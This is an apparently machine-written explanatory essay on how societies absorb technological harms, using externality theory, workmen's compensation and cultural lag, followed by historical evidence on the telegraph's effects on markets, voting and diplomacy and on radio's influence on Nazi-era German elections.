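# How societies have absorbed the harms of new technologies, and which institutions and risks leave no room for error

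## What does it mean for a society to absorb the harms of a technology?

A society absorbs the harm of a technology when it notices the harm, traces it to its cause, and reduces it or compensates for it until life can carry on, with or without the technology. Many technologies that people now take for granted did serious damage when they were new. Coal furnaces blackened the air of industrial cities, factory machines maimed workers, and cars filled the streets with exhaust. In many such cases, people eventually reduced the damage to a level they could live with. People often cite this record as a reason not to worry too much about the newest technology, but whether it is a good reason depends on how absorption works and what it requires.

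### Costs that nobody charges for

Economists call this kind of harm an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who took no part in the decision and is not included in the price. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the wording varies among authors, but definitions usually center on an uncompensated cost to third parties.

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase describes a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighboring farmer's unfenced field and eat the crop, which sells at $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so the third steer costs the farmer $3 a year. Suppose this steer would earn the rancher $2 a year after the ordinary expenses of keeping it. A rancher who doesn't have to pay for the damage will buy it. The farmer's $3 loss is the externality, and because it exceeds the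 rancher's gain, the two are together $1 a year poorer.

An earlier economist, Arthur Pigou, called such costs "uncharged disservices" in *The Economics of Welfare*. He proposed that the state correct them with taxes and reward uncharged benefits with bounties. A $3 tax on the third steer turns the rancher's $2 profit into a $1 loss, so the rancher doesn't buy it. If the steer would earn $5 before the tax, the rancher still buys it, which is the right result because the meat is then worth more than the lost crop.

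Coase thought this framing left out half the problem. Protecting the farmer harms the rancher, so the question is which harm is more serious. If bargaining costs nothing, the two can settle it themselves. The farmer will pay up to $3 to be rid of the third steer, the rancher will take anything over $2, and they strike a deal. If the rancher is liable for the damage instead, the herd ends up the same size; the law determines only who pays whom. Economists call this the Coase theorem, although Cooter (1982) pointed out in *The Cost of Coase* that Coase never stated it in his paper. Coase considered costless bargaining very unrealistic, because people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. He accepted that government regulation might do better than any bargain when smoke drifts over a whole city, but warned that regulation is itself expensive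 and that doing nothing is sometimes cheapest.

Both remedies work best when someone can put a monetary value on the damage. Pigou cites a 1918 investigation that did this for smoke. The Manchester Air Pollution Advisory Board collected 100 comparable household washing bills from Manchester and 100 from Harrogate, a clean town. Manchester's working-class households each spent an extra 7½ old pence a week on fuel and soap, which came to over £290,000 a year for a city of three quarters of a million people. The figure leaves out the extra labour and the harm to people's lungs. The Board could calculate it because washing dirty sheets costs money and Harrogate provided a comparison.

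Harms to trust, attention or shared beliefs are usually hard to measure. Trust has no market price. A household can see soot on its washing, but a person who believes something false takes it to be true and reports no damage. The work of checking and correcting is visible, but it is spread across many people, and Faivre and Cen observe that the harm is hard to attribute to any particular output, platform or later decision. Often there is also no unaffected population to compare with. *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026) likens trust in shared information to a fishery: everyone depends on the stock, heavy use runs it down, and it does not refill by itself. The paper acknowledges that this is an analogy.

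*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) puts a similar idea into an equation. In simplified notation, trust T changes at the rate ξR − δP − μT, where P is the flow of polluted content, R is whatever restores trust, and the Greek letters are constants. The paper concludes that persistent pollution can push a society into a low-trust trap. The equation alone supports a milder conclusion, that for any steady level of pollution and repair, trust settles at (ξR − δP)/μ and climbs again if pollution falls. A trap needs a feedback, such as the one in *Modeling Misinformation*, where a fall in trust changes how much effort it takes to engage with credible sources. With that feedback, the damage from one more false story depends on how much trust is left, so no fixed charge per story could be right for long.

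*No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) proposes a Pigouvian tax on digital platforms for capturing users' attention, partly to pay for the harm and partly to start a public debate about attention that companies now collect for free. *Audited Auctions* (2026) argues that pricing such effects directly is impractical, because estimating them is costly and people who promote content have an incentive to do so whatever its social value. These positions are partly compatible, since a tax can raise money and discourage an activity without being set at the correct rate, but nobody has the measure of harm needed to calculate that rate.

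Pigou had already identified a case where a tax fails for a different reason. Deceiving customers does harm from the first instance, so there is no optimal amount of it above zero, and Pigou concluded that only prohibition would do. Prohibition is workable for false weights, which an inspector can check against accurate ones, but much less workable for opinions.

### From injury to remedy

A society absorbs a technology's harms in five steps: the harm occurs, people notice it, they trace it to its cause, they respond, and somebody enforces the response. Taxes, bargains and bans are all responses, so they depend on the first three steps. In the sociology of law, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, by Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, described how an injury becomes a legal dispute by "naming, blaming, claiming", and stressed that each of these stages is unstable and often incomplete.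 The same is true when the injured party is a large part of the population.

Industrial accidents in the United States show where things stick. The American sociologist William Ogburn studied them in 1922.

The harm was immediate, as with crushed hands, but not all harms are. Faivre and Cen note that a loss of privacy often has no noticeable effect until someone exposes or misuses the data.

Society was slow to notice the harm of industrial work because nobody had counted the deaths. A single death in a mill looks like a misfortune unless a count shows that it is part of a pattern. Ogburn had to estimate the deaths for 1870 by applying a death rate from 1913 to the 3.5 million men then in industrial occupations, which gave about 3,500.

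The courts went wrong in tracing injuries to their causes. The common law of negligence had developed around simple tools and small workshops, and courts applying it looked for a guilty individual. Employers could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been injured through a fellow worker's fault. Each defence attributed the injury to somebody's conduct. Ogburn thought that much of the cause lay in machine industry itself, which would keep injuring a predictable number of people however careful they were.

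The eventual response was workmen's compensation, under which an injured worker receives a payment fixed by the type of injury and does not have to prove fault. Germany had such a scheme in 1884, so the United States already had a model to follow. Maryland passed a limited law in 1902, Montana in 1909 and New York a general one in 1910, and courts struck down all of them. Ogburn also blamed the delay on legislatures that met only every two years, and on the difficulty of getting the whole society to pass a law when it was workers who felt the need for it.

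Enforcement matters because a legal right can be worth little without it. Under the older liability statutes, injured people had to sue, and in the 1900s insurers in New York paid out on about one reported injury in eight. Compensation laws made payment almost automatic. Pigou similarly argued that laws against fraudulent company promotion work only if public inspectors can bring the case, so that the cheated investor does not have to.

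By January 1922, 42 of the 48 states had compensation laws in force. In one group of iron and steel plants, the frequency of accidents fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, though Ogburn did not attribute the whole decline to the laws. Missouri adopted a law in 1919, but its voters repealed it. On the whole, American society absorbed the harm of workplace accidents, but a society can absorb a harm that ruins many of its members. On Ogburn's rough assumption of a constant death rate, some 300,000 men died at work between 1870 and 1910, while this harm was being absorbed.

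### Why the remedy comes late

Ogburn called the delay cultural lag. Technology changes, but the laws, customs and institutions that suited the old conditions stay the same for years or decades. He put the lag for industrial accidents at about half a century, from 1850–70 to around 1915. The encyclopedia article *Cultural Lag* gives the better-known later example of road builders taking years to adapt roads to the speed of cars. Ogburn thought other parts of a culture could also change first, as in early Buddhist India, where he said religion drove change in the rest of the culture.

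Critics found the concept too subjective. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* attributes its long life to the way it let social scientists take sides on social questions while appearing only to measure something. The accident study partly supports this criticism. Its end date is firm because it comes from dated statutes, but its starting date rests on a judgement about when industry had grown large enough that the law *ought* to have changed. Anyone who prefers another remedy will calculate a different delay. Delay is normal, but the comparison with Germany, which survives this criticism, shows that its length can vary. German factories posed much the same problem, and German workers had compensation some thirty years before most American workers.

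Technologies become harder to change during the lag, so delay does more than let harm accumulate. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers and legislators could easily have altered its design and use, but they had no way to foresee leaded petrol or smog. Decades later everyone could see the smog, but other technologies had grown up around the car and would have had to change with it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that waiting is hard to avoid because many effects appear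 only after people have deployed a technology widely and built it into their economic and social life, which also makes it hard to remove.

Collingridge advised giving up on prediction and making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people discover a mistake quickly and can undo it cheaply. Croy objects that this advice still depends on prediction. Flexibility costs money, and a developer who cannot foresee what will go wrong cannot know how much of it to buy, since the mistakes might turn out to be trivial. Croy adds that total ignorance is rare and that someone planning for electric cars in 1990, for example, could forecast far more than someone looking at the first motor cars. The objection seems right about how much to spend on flexibility, but if two designs are equally promising, the one that people can back out of is still the better choice. Being able to back out helps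 only if somebody is still in a position to correct the mistake after it happens.

### What absorption depends on

Brian Schrader's essay *Load-Bearing Walls* applies to social life the distinction builders make between walls that hold up the roof and walls that only divide a room. A load-bearing institution is a rule, custom or organisation whose removal makes something else fail, because nothing takes over its work in time. Without a statistical office's counts, for example, nobody may notice the next wave of accidents, though the office looks like overhead to anyone cutting a budget. People often can't see what an institution supports until it is gone, so under the rule known as Chesterton's fence, reformers should find out why an institution exists before they remove it.

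Risks can similarly be divided into survivable and non-survivable ones. After a survivable risk comes about, a society can still recover, learn and change course. A non-survivable risk ends the society or permanently destroys its ability to recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies risks more finely, by how many people they affect and how badly, but this distinction matters most for absorption. Survivable harms can be severe; 300,000 deaths over forty years were survivable in this sense. With a non-survivable risk, the sequence stops after its first step, because once the harm occurs there is nobody left to notice it, or nobody with the means to act. Compensation is no help, and a tax would have to be imposed beforehand, at a rate based on an event that has never happened. Faivre and Cen face this problem when they list catastrophic risk among the externalities of advanced AI, and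 they class the expected harm as inherently speculative.

Absorbing a technology's harms requires institutions that still work, people left to learn from the harm, and enough time. The response in the accident case depended on all three. Legislatures could pass a law, and by the end a federal bureau was counting the injured. A large working population was still alive to press for change. The country could take half a century to respond because accidents, though they killed at a shocking rate, never threatened to bring it down.

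The conditions also depend on one another. Losing an institution lengthens the lag between harm and remedy, and a longer lag gives a technology more time to become entrenched. A society that has let its courts or health services decay may fail to recover from a shock it would once have survived. The speed of the harm matters as much as its size, because a remedy that takes fifty years comes too late for damage that becomes irreversible in five.

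Smoke and trust also differ in more than pricing. Manchester's smoke dirtied the sheets, but it did not stop the Advisory Board from collecting washing bills or the public from believing the total. A technology that weakens people's confidence in counts, courts or newspapers damages what they would use to notice and trace the harm. The loss of trust can therefore be both a harm to absorb and a reason absorption fails.

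## How did the telegraph change the way people thought and governments decided?

The electric telegraph sends messages along a wire as pulses of current, which an operator at the other end turns back into words. Samuel Morse and his associates opened the first American line, about 40 miles from Washington to Baltimore, in May 1844. By 1850 private companies had built 12,000 miles of line in the United States, and in 1866, after several failures, a lasting cable connected Britain with North America. Before the telegraph, news moved no faster than a horse, a train or a ship. When President William Harrison died in 1841, Cleveland newspapers reported it five days later and those in St. Louis nine days later.

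Newspapers, markets and embassies soon began to depend on the telegraph, and societies rely on these institutions to learn what is happening to them. Many people expected faster news to make nations understand each other and stop fighting. Later writers have credited or blamed the telegraph for changes in language, speculation and timekeeping, and for how hastily governments went to war. Good measurements now support a few of these claims.

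### Messages that outran people and goods

In *Communication as Culture* (1989), the American communication scholar James Carey argued that the telegraph changed common sense. Messages used to travel only as fast as whatever carried them, and people used the word "communication" for moving goods as well as for sending messages. The telegraph separated communication from transport. Railroads saw the use of this early. The Boston and Worcester Railroad had kept horses every five miles along its line so that riders could warn engineers of a coming collision. With a telegraph, a dispatcher could control trains many miles away, because the warning now travelled faster than the train.

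News changed because telegraph companies charged by the word. The wire services, agencies that sold one report to many papers, needed a short text that a paper of any party could print and that readers would understand the same way in Maine and California. Carey argues that this flattened the language of journalism into something like scientific prose and drove out the tall story, the hoax and much irony, which depend on writer and readers knowing each other's ways. Where a correspondent had once described and analysed an event in a long letter, a local reporter now wired the bare facts and someone in a distant newsroom wrote the story.

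Suppose wheat sells for $1.00 a bushel in Cincinnati and $1.20 in St. Louis, and shipping costs 10 cents a bushel. A merchant who knows both prices can buy in Cincinnati, sell in St. Louis and keep 10 cents a bushel. Economists call this arbitrage, and it is profitable only while few people know both prices. Once dealers in both cities get both prices by telegraph, their trading narrows the gap until it roughly equals the cost of shipping.

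Carey argues that speculators then began to bet on price differences between dates instead of places, because the telegraph could not transmit future prices. In a futures contract, a seller agrees, for example, in August to deliver wheat in October at a set price, and gains if the market price has fallen by then. Most futures traders never intend to handle any wheat. They trade warehouse receipts, which can stand for any bushel in the grain elevator only if the bushels are alike, so the grain industry began to mix grain and sort it into standard grades. Farmers and buyers then faced prices that responded to events anywhere and had little to do with the local harvest.

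Standard time came last. Until 18 November 1883, most American towns set their clocks by the sun or by a larger town nearby. Noon in Boston was 11:48 in Albany. Wisconsin had 39 local times, and the railroads used 58. William Allen, a civil engineer, drew up a plan for the railroads that divided the country into four zones. On the day of the change, timekeepers in Chicago, connected by telegraph to an observatory in Pennsylvania, stopped the clocks at noon and restarted them 9 minutes and 32 seconds later. Some people held mass meetings, and others objected on religious grounds to a noon that was not set by the sun. But within months, large numbers of towns were switching. Congress did not make the zones official until the First World War. This cultural lag of about 35 years seems to have done little harm.

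### What Carey documents and what Carey infers

The dates, the timetables and the workings of the grain trade are well documented, but the causes are less certain, and some of Carey's own figures weaken the case that the telegraph was responsible. One measure of the average price difference between American markets fell from 9.3 to 4.8 between 1816 and 1842, before Morse had opened a line. In the 1820s, prices in Cincinnati took two years to follow a disturbance in Eastern markets. By 1840 they took four months, and by 1857 they followed at once. Most of that improvement therefore came before the telegraph, when Americans were building canals, turnpikes and the first railroads. Carey concedes that good before-and-after measures are missing.

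Carey also retreats from the boldest claim, that the telegraph opened the future to speculation. The East India Company was trading warrants, papers that transferred ownership of goods without moving them, as early as 1733. Later, cotton crossed the Atlantic under sail while news and samples went ahead by steamer, and merchants sold the cargo before it arrived. The cotton trade supports Carey's argument that speculation arises when news travels faster than goods, but it also shows that a fast enough ship could make this possible without the telegraph.

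Chicago's commodity exchange opened in 1848, the year the telegraph reached the city, and Carey thinks this was no coincidence. But the city's first railroad and the canal connecting it to the Mississippi basin also opened that year. Both brought in grain to trade, so the dates alone are not enough to separate their effects from the telegraph's.

Carey's explanation of standard time has a similar problem. He attributes standard time to the technological power of the telegraph, but in his own narrative the pressure came from railroads, with their colliding trains and unreadable timetables. A wire wasn't strictly necessary either. Carey describes a clock that was set each morning in London and carried by train and ferry to Dublin to keep Irish clocks in step with English ones. The telegraph did make it much easier to coordinate time across a continent, but that is a more modest claim.

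The argument about language is plausible, but Carey doesn't measure how newspaper prose changed. Publishers who wanted readers from both parties had a commercial reason to tone down partisanship even without the telegraph. The evidence is thinnest on empire. Carey argues that cables let London dictate to colonial governors who had previously acted on their own, which fits what happened to ambassadors. He also treats it as significant that the word "empire" entered the language around 1870, but English speakers had been using it for centuries by then.

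None of this refutes the idea that people came to think differently about time, distance and markets. Carey was interpreting a culture, and he warned that it is easy to overstate how revolutionary the telegraph was. But two economists have tested the parts of the argument about prices and news with natural experiments, which use an accident of history in place of random assignment.

### Cotton prices before and after the Atlantic cable

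Claudia Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, studied the transatlantic cable that began working on 28 July 1866. Cotton was then the most important good traded between the United States and Britain. Merchants bought it in New York and shipped it to Liverpool to sell to mill owners. They had to guess what price it would fetch on arrival, because their latest news from Liverpool was on average ten working days old. The cable cut that delay to little more than one day. Its timing was close to accidental, since engineers had been failing for almost ten years and nobody could have planned a season's trade around their fifth attempt.

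The *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury* printed daily prices for the same grade of cotton and reported the arrival of each ship or telegram bringing prices from across the Atlantic. Steinwender used these reports to build a record of 604 working days, covering the year before the transatlantic cable opened and the year after. It shows what merchants knew each day as well as what they paid.

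| Daily average | Year before the cable | Year after the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest news, in working days | 10.03 | 1.31 |
| Liverpool price minus New York price, in pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Cotton shipped from New York to Liverpool, in bales | 460 | 632 |

The average price gap fell by 35 percent, and its variance, a measure of how widely it swung from day to day, fell by 93 percent. The fall in variance is the more reliable result, because it is about as large after adjusting for the drop in cotton prices over these two years. As a share of the New York price, the average gap only fell from about 16 percent to about 14 percent. Steinwender has a good reason to measure the gap in pence, though, since most shipping costs depended on weight.

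The American Civil War had ended only three months before the record begins, so the gap between the two prices might have narrowed anyway as the cotton trade settled down. Steinwender allowed for shipping costs and the supply of cotton reaching New York, and left out several weeks in May 1866 when the threat of war between Austria and Prussia had made exporting unprofitable. The average gap still fell by the same amount. The weather provides better evidence. Before the cable, a steamer might take one week to cross the Atlantic or more than two, depending on the wind. The two prices drifted further apart when ships were slow and news was old, and they did so again when the cable broke down after 1866. Recovery from the war can't explain a pattern that followed the arrival of individual ships.

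Faster news also changed how much cotton merchants shipped. When their information was old, they tended to miss the start of a boom in Liverpool and ship too little. Steinwender estimates the gain from the cable at 8 percent of the annual value of American cotton exports, about three-quarters of it from cotton arriving when mills wanted it. The prices and shipments were observed directly, but the estimate depends on an economic model of supply and demand.

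The results fit the first half of Carey's argument about trade well and are compatible with the second half. Merchants began transatlantic futures trading in cotton around 1868 or 1869, and organised exchanges for it followed in the 1870s. Price differences between places had therefore already shrunk when futures trading grew, which is the order Carey's argument requires. People in the trade credited the cable with this growth, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

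### National news and American voters

Tianyi Wang (2025), in *The Electric Telegraph, News Coverage, and Political Participation*, studied the presidential election years from 1840 to 1852 to find out whether faster news changed elections. Only big-city daily papers could afford to gather news by telegraph, but small-town weeklies received the dailies free by mail and copied from them. A town could get fresher news from Washington without having a telegraph office. Fayette, Missouri, had no line in these years, but its weekly paper printed Washington news ten days sooner once the wires reached St. Louis, 120 miles away.

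Wang gave every county an "effective distance" from Washington. Up to 1844 this was the actual distance, and for 1848 and 1852 it was the distance to the nearest daily newspaper with a telegraph connection to Washington. Wang then compared changes in turnout among counties of the same state in the same year, so the result could not come from nationwide excitement, a change in state election law, or a lasting difference between counties.

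Each 100-mile cut in effective distance raised turnout in presidential elections by about 1.2 percentage points. A cut of about 260 miles, a more typical difference between counties, raised it by 3.2 points. These figures cover white men, since almost nobody else could vote. The main worry is that telegraph companies built lines to prosperous, growing places where turnout might have risen anyway. But counties that later gained faster news had shown no unusual trend in turnout between 1840 and 1844, and the effect also appeared in counties more than 50 miles from any line.

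In elections for the House of Representatives, Wang at first found almost no effect. In many counties, though, a party ran a candidate for president but none for the House, so its supporters had less reason to vote in the House race. When Wang excluded those counties, the House results looked much like the presidential ones. The explanation is reasonable, but Wang offered it after seeing the first result, so the presidential figures deserve more weight.

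With faster news, more people voted, but Wang found little evidence that party vote shares changed and no evidence that members of Congress voted differently or introduced more bills.

Wang counted words in 102 small-town weeklies from the 1840s. For each 100-mile cut in effective distance, "Congress" appeared about 5 percent more often, "slavery" about 10 percent more often, and the name of the paper's own town about 4 percent less often. The turnout effect was also somewhat larger in counties that had a newspaper. The news therefore probably drew people to the polls, though no survey from the 1840s can show what voters knew or why they voted.

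The word counts partly support Carey too. The telegraph made local papers less local in their subjects, but the counts can't show whether their style became more neutral. Wang describes the result as a national conversation on important issues, which may make it sound healthier than it was. One of those issues was slavery, and the country was at war over it nine years after the data end. Higher turnout is a sign of engagement, but people can become more engaged in politics because they fear the other side more.

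### Diplomats and the loss of time

In 1840, an ambassador facing a crisis often had to act first and report later, because instructions took weeks or months to arrive. With the telegraph, they took less than a day. The historian David Paull Nickles traced the consequences in *Under the Wire* (2003). Control moved from embassies to foreign ministries. Embassy staff, many of them unused to steady work, now spent their days enciphering and deciphering messages. Public opinion, which had generally formed after a crisis was over, now formed while ministers were still deciding. In a review of the book, Donald Steury (2004) describes diplomats as nostalgic for the slow weeks in which "alternatives could be explored and tempers cooled."

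The *Trent* affair is the favourite example of how slow news could help prevent a war. On 8 November 1861, during the American Civil War, a US Navy captain stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and took off two Confederate envoys. Northerners were already treating the captain as a hero when the news reached Britain on 25 November, and Congress later praised him too. The British government protested vigorously, and war seemed possible. On 26 December, almost seven weeks after the seizure, Lincoln's government decided to release the envoys. An Atlantic cable had failed in 1858, so every message went by ship, and Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Trent Affair* describes the delay as critical to preventing a war.

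That may well be right, but it is a judgement about how the crisis would have gone with a working cable. Slow news could also start a war. In June 1812 the United States declared war on Britain two days after the British government had announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions Americans most resented. News of the announcement was still crossing the Atlantic. A cable might have ended the quarrel within hours.

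Some of the telegraph's dangers had little to do with speed. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* tells how a German prince agreed in June 1870 to become king of Spain. The Spanish delegate telegraphed Madrid that he would be back by 26 June, in time for the parliament to vote, but a cipher clerk mistakenly changed the date to 9 July. Parliament adjourned, the secret leaked, and France, which did not want a relative of the Prussian king on the Spanish throne, was at war with Prussia by the end of July. The clerk's mistake did not cause France's objection, but with the correct date, parliament might have elected the prince before France learned of the plan.

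As Steury points out, telegrams were also much easier to copy in secret than letters, which governments had always opened. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram offering Mexico the return of its lost territories if it joined Germany in a war against the United States. The Royal Navy had cut Germany's own cables, so the message went through the US State Department's service, which Germany had permission to use for peace negotiations and which ran over cables the British controlled. British naval intelligence deciphered the message and passed it to Washington while hiding how it had got it. The story broke on 1 March, and the United States declared war on Germany in April. German submarines had already resumed unrestricted attacks on shipping, so the Zimmermann telegram was only one reason.

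The cost of telegrams also slowed communication. Steury reports that an enciphered message Secretary of State William Seward sent to France in November 1866 cost $19,540.50, three times his annual salary. On 13 July 1914, an American consular official in Budapest wrote to warn Washington that war was coming. He sent a letter instead of a telegram because his superiors had told him to save money. It arrived on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

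### July 1914

The most serious harm attributed to the telegraph is its part in the outbreak of the First World War. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. By 4 August most of Europe's great powers were at war. In the last days before war, telegrams reached every capital faster than ministers could absorb them. On 27 July the French ambassador in St. Petersburg wrote in his diary that the telegrams and calls had overwhelmed him and that his head was spinning. Teodoras Žukas (2026), in *Cousins on the Brink*, cites Nickles's view that the volume of telegrams added to the confusion and anxiety and made good decisions harder.

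The best reply is that Vienna had plenty of time. It did not send Serbia an ultimatum until 25 days after the assassination. Annika Mombauer explains the wait in 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war. Many soldiers were on leave to bring in the harvest, and recalling them would have alarmed other governments and endangered the food supply. The French president was also visiting Russia, and Vienna did not want the two allies to discuss the ultimatum face to face. It delivered the ultimatum on 23 July, as he was leaving by sea.

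Austria-Hungary's leaders had more than three weeks to reflect, and they spent much of that time planning a war and writing demands they expected Serbia to refuse. A slower telegraph would not have changed their minds. But the other powers had far less time, because Vienna had kept its plans from them and then gave Serbia only 48 hours to answer. Mombauer notes that the British foreign secretary was still proposing mediation after that. So the argument that haste did harm still applies to London, Paris and St. Petersburg, but Vienna deliberately caused much of that haste.

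One exchange of telegrams briefly slowed the move to war. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, who were related and signed themselves "Willy" and "Nicky", telegraphed each other directly from 28 July to 1 August. On 29 July the Tsar ordered the whole Russian army to mobilise. That evening a telegram arrived from the Kaiser, and within 20 minutes the Tsar cancelled the order and limited mobilisation to the forces facing Austria-Hungary. A letter would have arrived too late to change his decision. The next day his foreign minister and the generals persuaded him to order full mobilisation again.

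Historians disagree about what the two emperors meant by their telegrams. Fritz Fischer, whose work in the 1960s put most of the blame for the war on Germany, thought the Kaiser's messages were insincere and meant to make Russia look like the aggressor. Gerd Krumeich thinks the first one reflected a real but brief change in German policy. Žukas finds that most recent historians treat the exchange as revealing but not decisive, since officials drafted or vetted much of it and neither ruler fully controlled his government. This judgement does not settle whether the mass of other telegrams wore down the people who had to answer them.

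Steury doubts that the telegraph changed diplomacy as much as diplomats complained it had. Senior ambassadors kept a good deal of influence, and after the first shock the profession "recovered, adjusted and coped." That sounds right for routine business, and it resembles how societies absorbed other new technologies. It is less reassuring about crises. They are rare, so a foreign ministry gets little practice at handling them by telegraph before it faces one that matters.

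### The forecasts of 1858

Engineers completed the first Atlantic cable in August 1858, and it worked for three weeks. Americans rang church bells and lit bonfires to celebrate its completion. In a message quoted in Mystic Stamp's *This day in history*, President James Buchanan hoped the cable would be "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship between the kindred nations." A newspaper editorial reproduced by the Walt Whitman Archive promised "a Golden Age of peace on earth and good will to man." The Boston minister Ezra Gannett foresaw a great assembly in which everyone would see and hear everyone else. Carey quotes two authors who thought old prejudices and hostilities could not continue.

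Permanent cables did no better at bringing peace. The American Civil War began in 1861 between states that the telegraph had already connected, and France and Prussia fought in 1870 over a quarrel conducted partly by wire. People still hoped for a long time that the telegraph would bring peace. According to Indicator's *We have always worried about new forms of communication*, admirers called an international telegraph conference in 1865 a "veritable Peace Congress", and people did not start complaining that diplomats had too much communication until after 1914. Britain and the United States had already been at peace with each other since 1815, so the cable can't explain much of why they stayed at peace.

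Some people had doubts from the start. The *New York Times* called news by cable superficial, sudden, unsifted and "too fast for the truth." Another sceptic of 1858, quoted by Pessimists Archive, asked whether cotton speculators made any more money by learning prices after five minutes instead of five days. Steinwender's work partly answers that question. The cotton trade as a whole was better off because more cotton reached the mills when they needed it, though the work doesn't show who received the gain.

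The more accurate forecasts came from people thinking about practical uses. In 1866 a New York newspaper predicted that the cable would tend to equalise prices, and it did. In 1845 a Philadelphia paper had predicted that the telegraph would increase the appetite for news, which fits what Wang found. An anonymous writer of the 1850s thought telegraphs would help Britain strengthen its rule over India, and Carey remarks that this writer understood the matter better than those who expected brotherhood. Austria-Hungary and Serbia went to war in 1914 even though they understood each other's aims fairly well, contrary to the optimists' assumption that nations fought because they misunderstood one another.

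The telegraph's effects on cotton prices, shipments, turnout and newspaper coverage have been easier to establish than its effects on thought and diplomacy, mainly because researchers had something to compare. The wires brought fresh news to some American counties years before others, and steamers carrying news reached New York on irregular days. But by 1914 every great power had the telegraph, so there is no July crisis without it to compare with the real one. The changes in common sense that Carey described are hard to test for the same reason, since no industrial country kept local time and face-to-face trade long enough to serve as a control. Whether slower messages would have kept the peace in 1914 remains a matter of interpretation, and the Anglo-American crises of 1812 and 1861 support opposite answers.

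## What did radio and television do to politics and public opinion?

Broadcasting sends one signal to everyone in range who has a receiver. A telegram went to a single address, and most people read telegraphed news only after an editor had chosen and printed it. Radio let a speaker talk to millions of people at once, in their homes, whether or not they could read. Germany had about 16,000 radio subscribers in May 1924 and almost five million at the end of 1933, usually with several listeners to a set. In Rwanda in the early 1990s, where many people could not read and few newspapers reached the countryside, radio was the only source of news for most of the population.

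Few people controlled the transmitters. Stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so a country can have only a limited number. In the 1920s, nine regional companies ran German radio, and a single agency produced the political news for all of them. Whoever ran that agency could change what much of the country heard from one week to the next, which nobody could do with thousands of newspapers.

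Politicians had little doubt that broadcasting gave them great power over opinion. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, declared in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. But he was in charge of German radio, so he had a strong motive to emphasize its importance.

### The panic of 1938

On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about a Martian invasion. The early scenes imitated news bulletins interrupting a programme of dance music. The next morning newspapers across the country reported that terrified listeners had fled their homes, and people have cited the story ever since as proof that audiences will believe anything they hear on the radio.

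The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow debunked the story of a mass panic in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013). A ratings company happened to be telephoning 5,000 households that evening to ask what they were listening to. About 2 percent named the Welles play or something like it, and nobody mentioned a news bulletin. Far more people had tuned in to a comedy show on NBC. Newspapers had lost advertising to radio during the Depression, so they had a motive to portray it as irresponsible.

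The large numbers came later, from the psychologist Hadley Cantril, who estimated in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) that six million people heard the play and that more than a million of them were frightened or disturbed. His figures relied on a poll taken six weeks after the broadcast, when most people had read about the panic, and they could include listeners who were disturbed but did not panic. The ratings survey is also limited, because it recorded who was listening and not how they felt. Some people certainly were frightened, and some telephoned the police, but neither source shows a nationwide panic.

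To measure the effects of broadcasts, researchers need to compare people who could receive them with similar people who could not. Hills, distance and limited transmitter power have created many such natural experiments by leaving some places without a signal.

### German radio before and after Hitler took office

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues compared more than 900 German districts over the five parliamentary elections from 1928 to March 1933. They calculated each district's signal strength from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain between them and the district, and confirmed that districts with a stronger signal had more radio subscribers.

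The political content of German radio changed twice during these years. Until 1929 stations kept out of politics, and reception made no measurable difference to the Nazi vote in 1928. The government then began to broadcast political news that favoured itself and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Over the next few years, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was good. In September 1930 the party won 18.2 percent of the vote, and Adena and colleagues estimate that it would have won 22.3 percent without radio.

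Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the country's radio stations. Nazi politicians had spoken on the radio four times in the previous ten years. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March they gave 28 radio speeches, 16 of them by Hitler. In that election, the Nazi vote rose more where reception was good. The party won 43.9 percent of the vote, and would have won an estimated 41.0 percent if radio broadcasts had stopped in January.

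Engineers had placed the transmitters in or near big cities, and districts with a strong signal had more white-collar workers and richer taxpayers. Much of Germany is also too flat for hills to create accidental differences in reception. But a lasting difference between districts cannot easily explain why the effect of radio changed direction when the message did. Adena and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the reception map fixed at several different dates, and each time they found that radio hurt the Nazis in 1930 and helped them in 1933. The Nazis took other measures in early 1933, such as arresting Communist leaders and attacking their opponents' meetings. The comparison accounts for the size and location of towns, so these measures could explain the result only if they followed the radio signal more closely than they followed town size and location.

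Radio's effect on the Nazi vote was modest compared with the party's overall rise. Government radio slowed the Nazis' growth, but their share of the vote still rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37.3 percent in July 1932. Nazi radio later added about three percentage points, when Hitler was already chancellor.

Researchers often express such effects as a persuasion rate, the share of the audience who changed their behaviour because of what they heard. If each subscription reached four voters, the rate was about 37 percent for the government's campaign in 1930 and about 10 percent for the Nazi campaign in 1933. The Nazis had only five weeks and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it, because they can stay at home instead.

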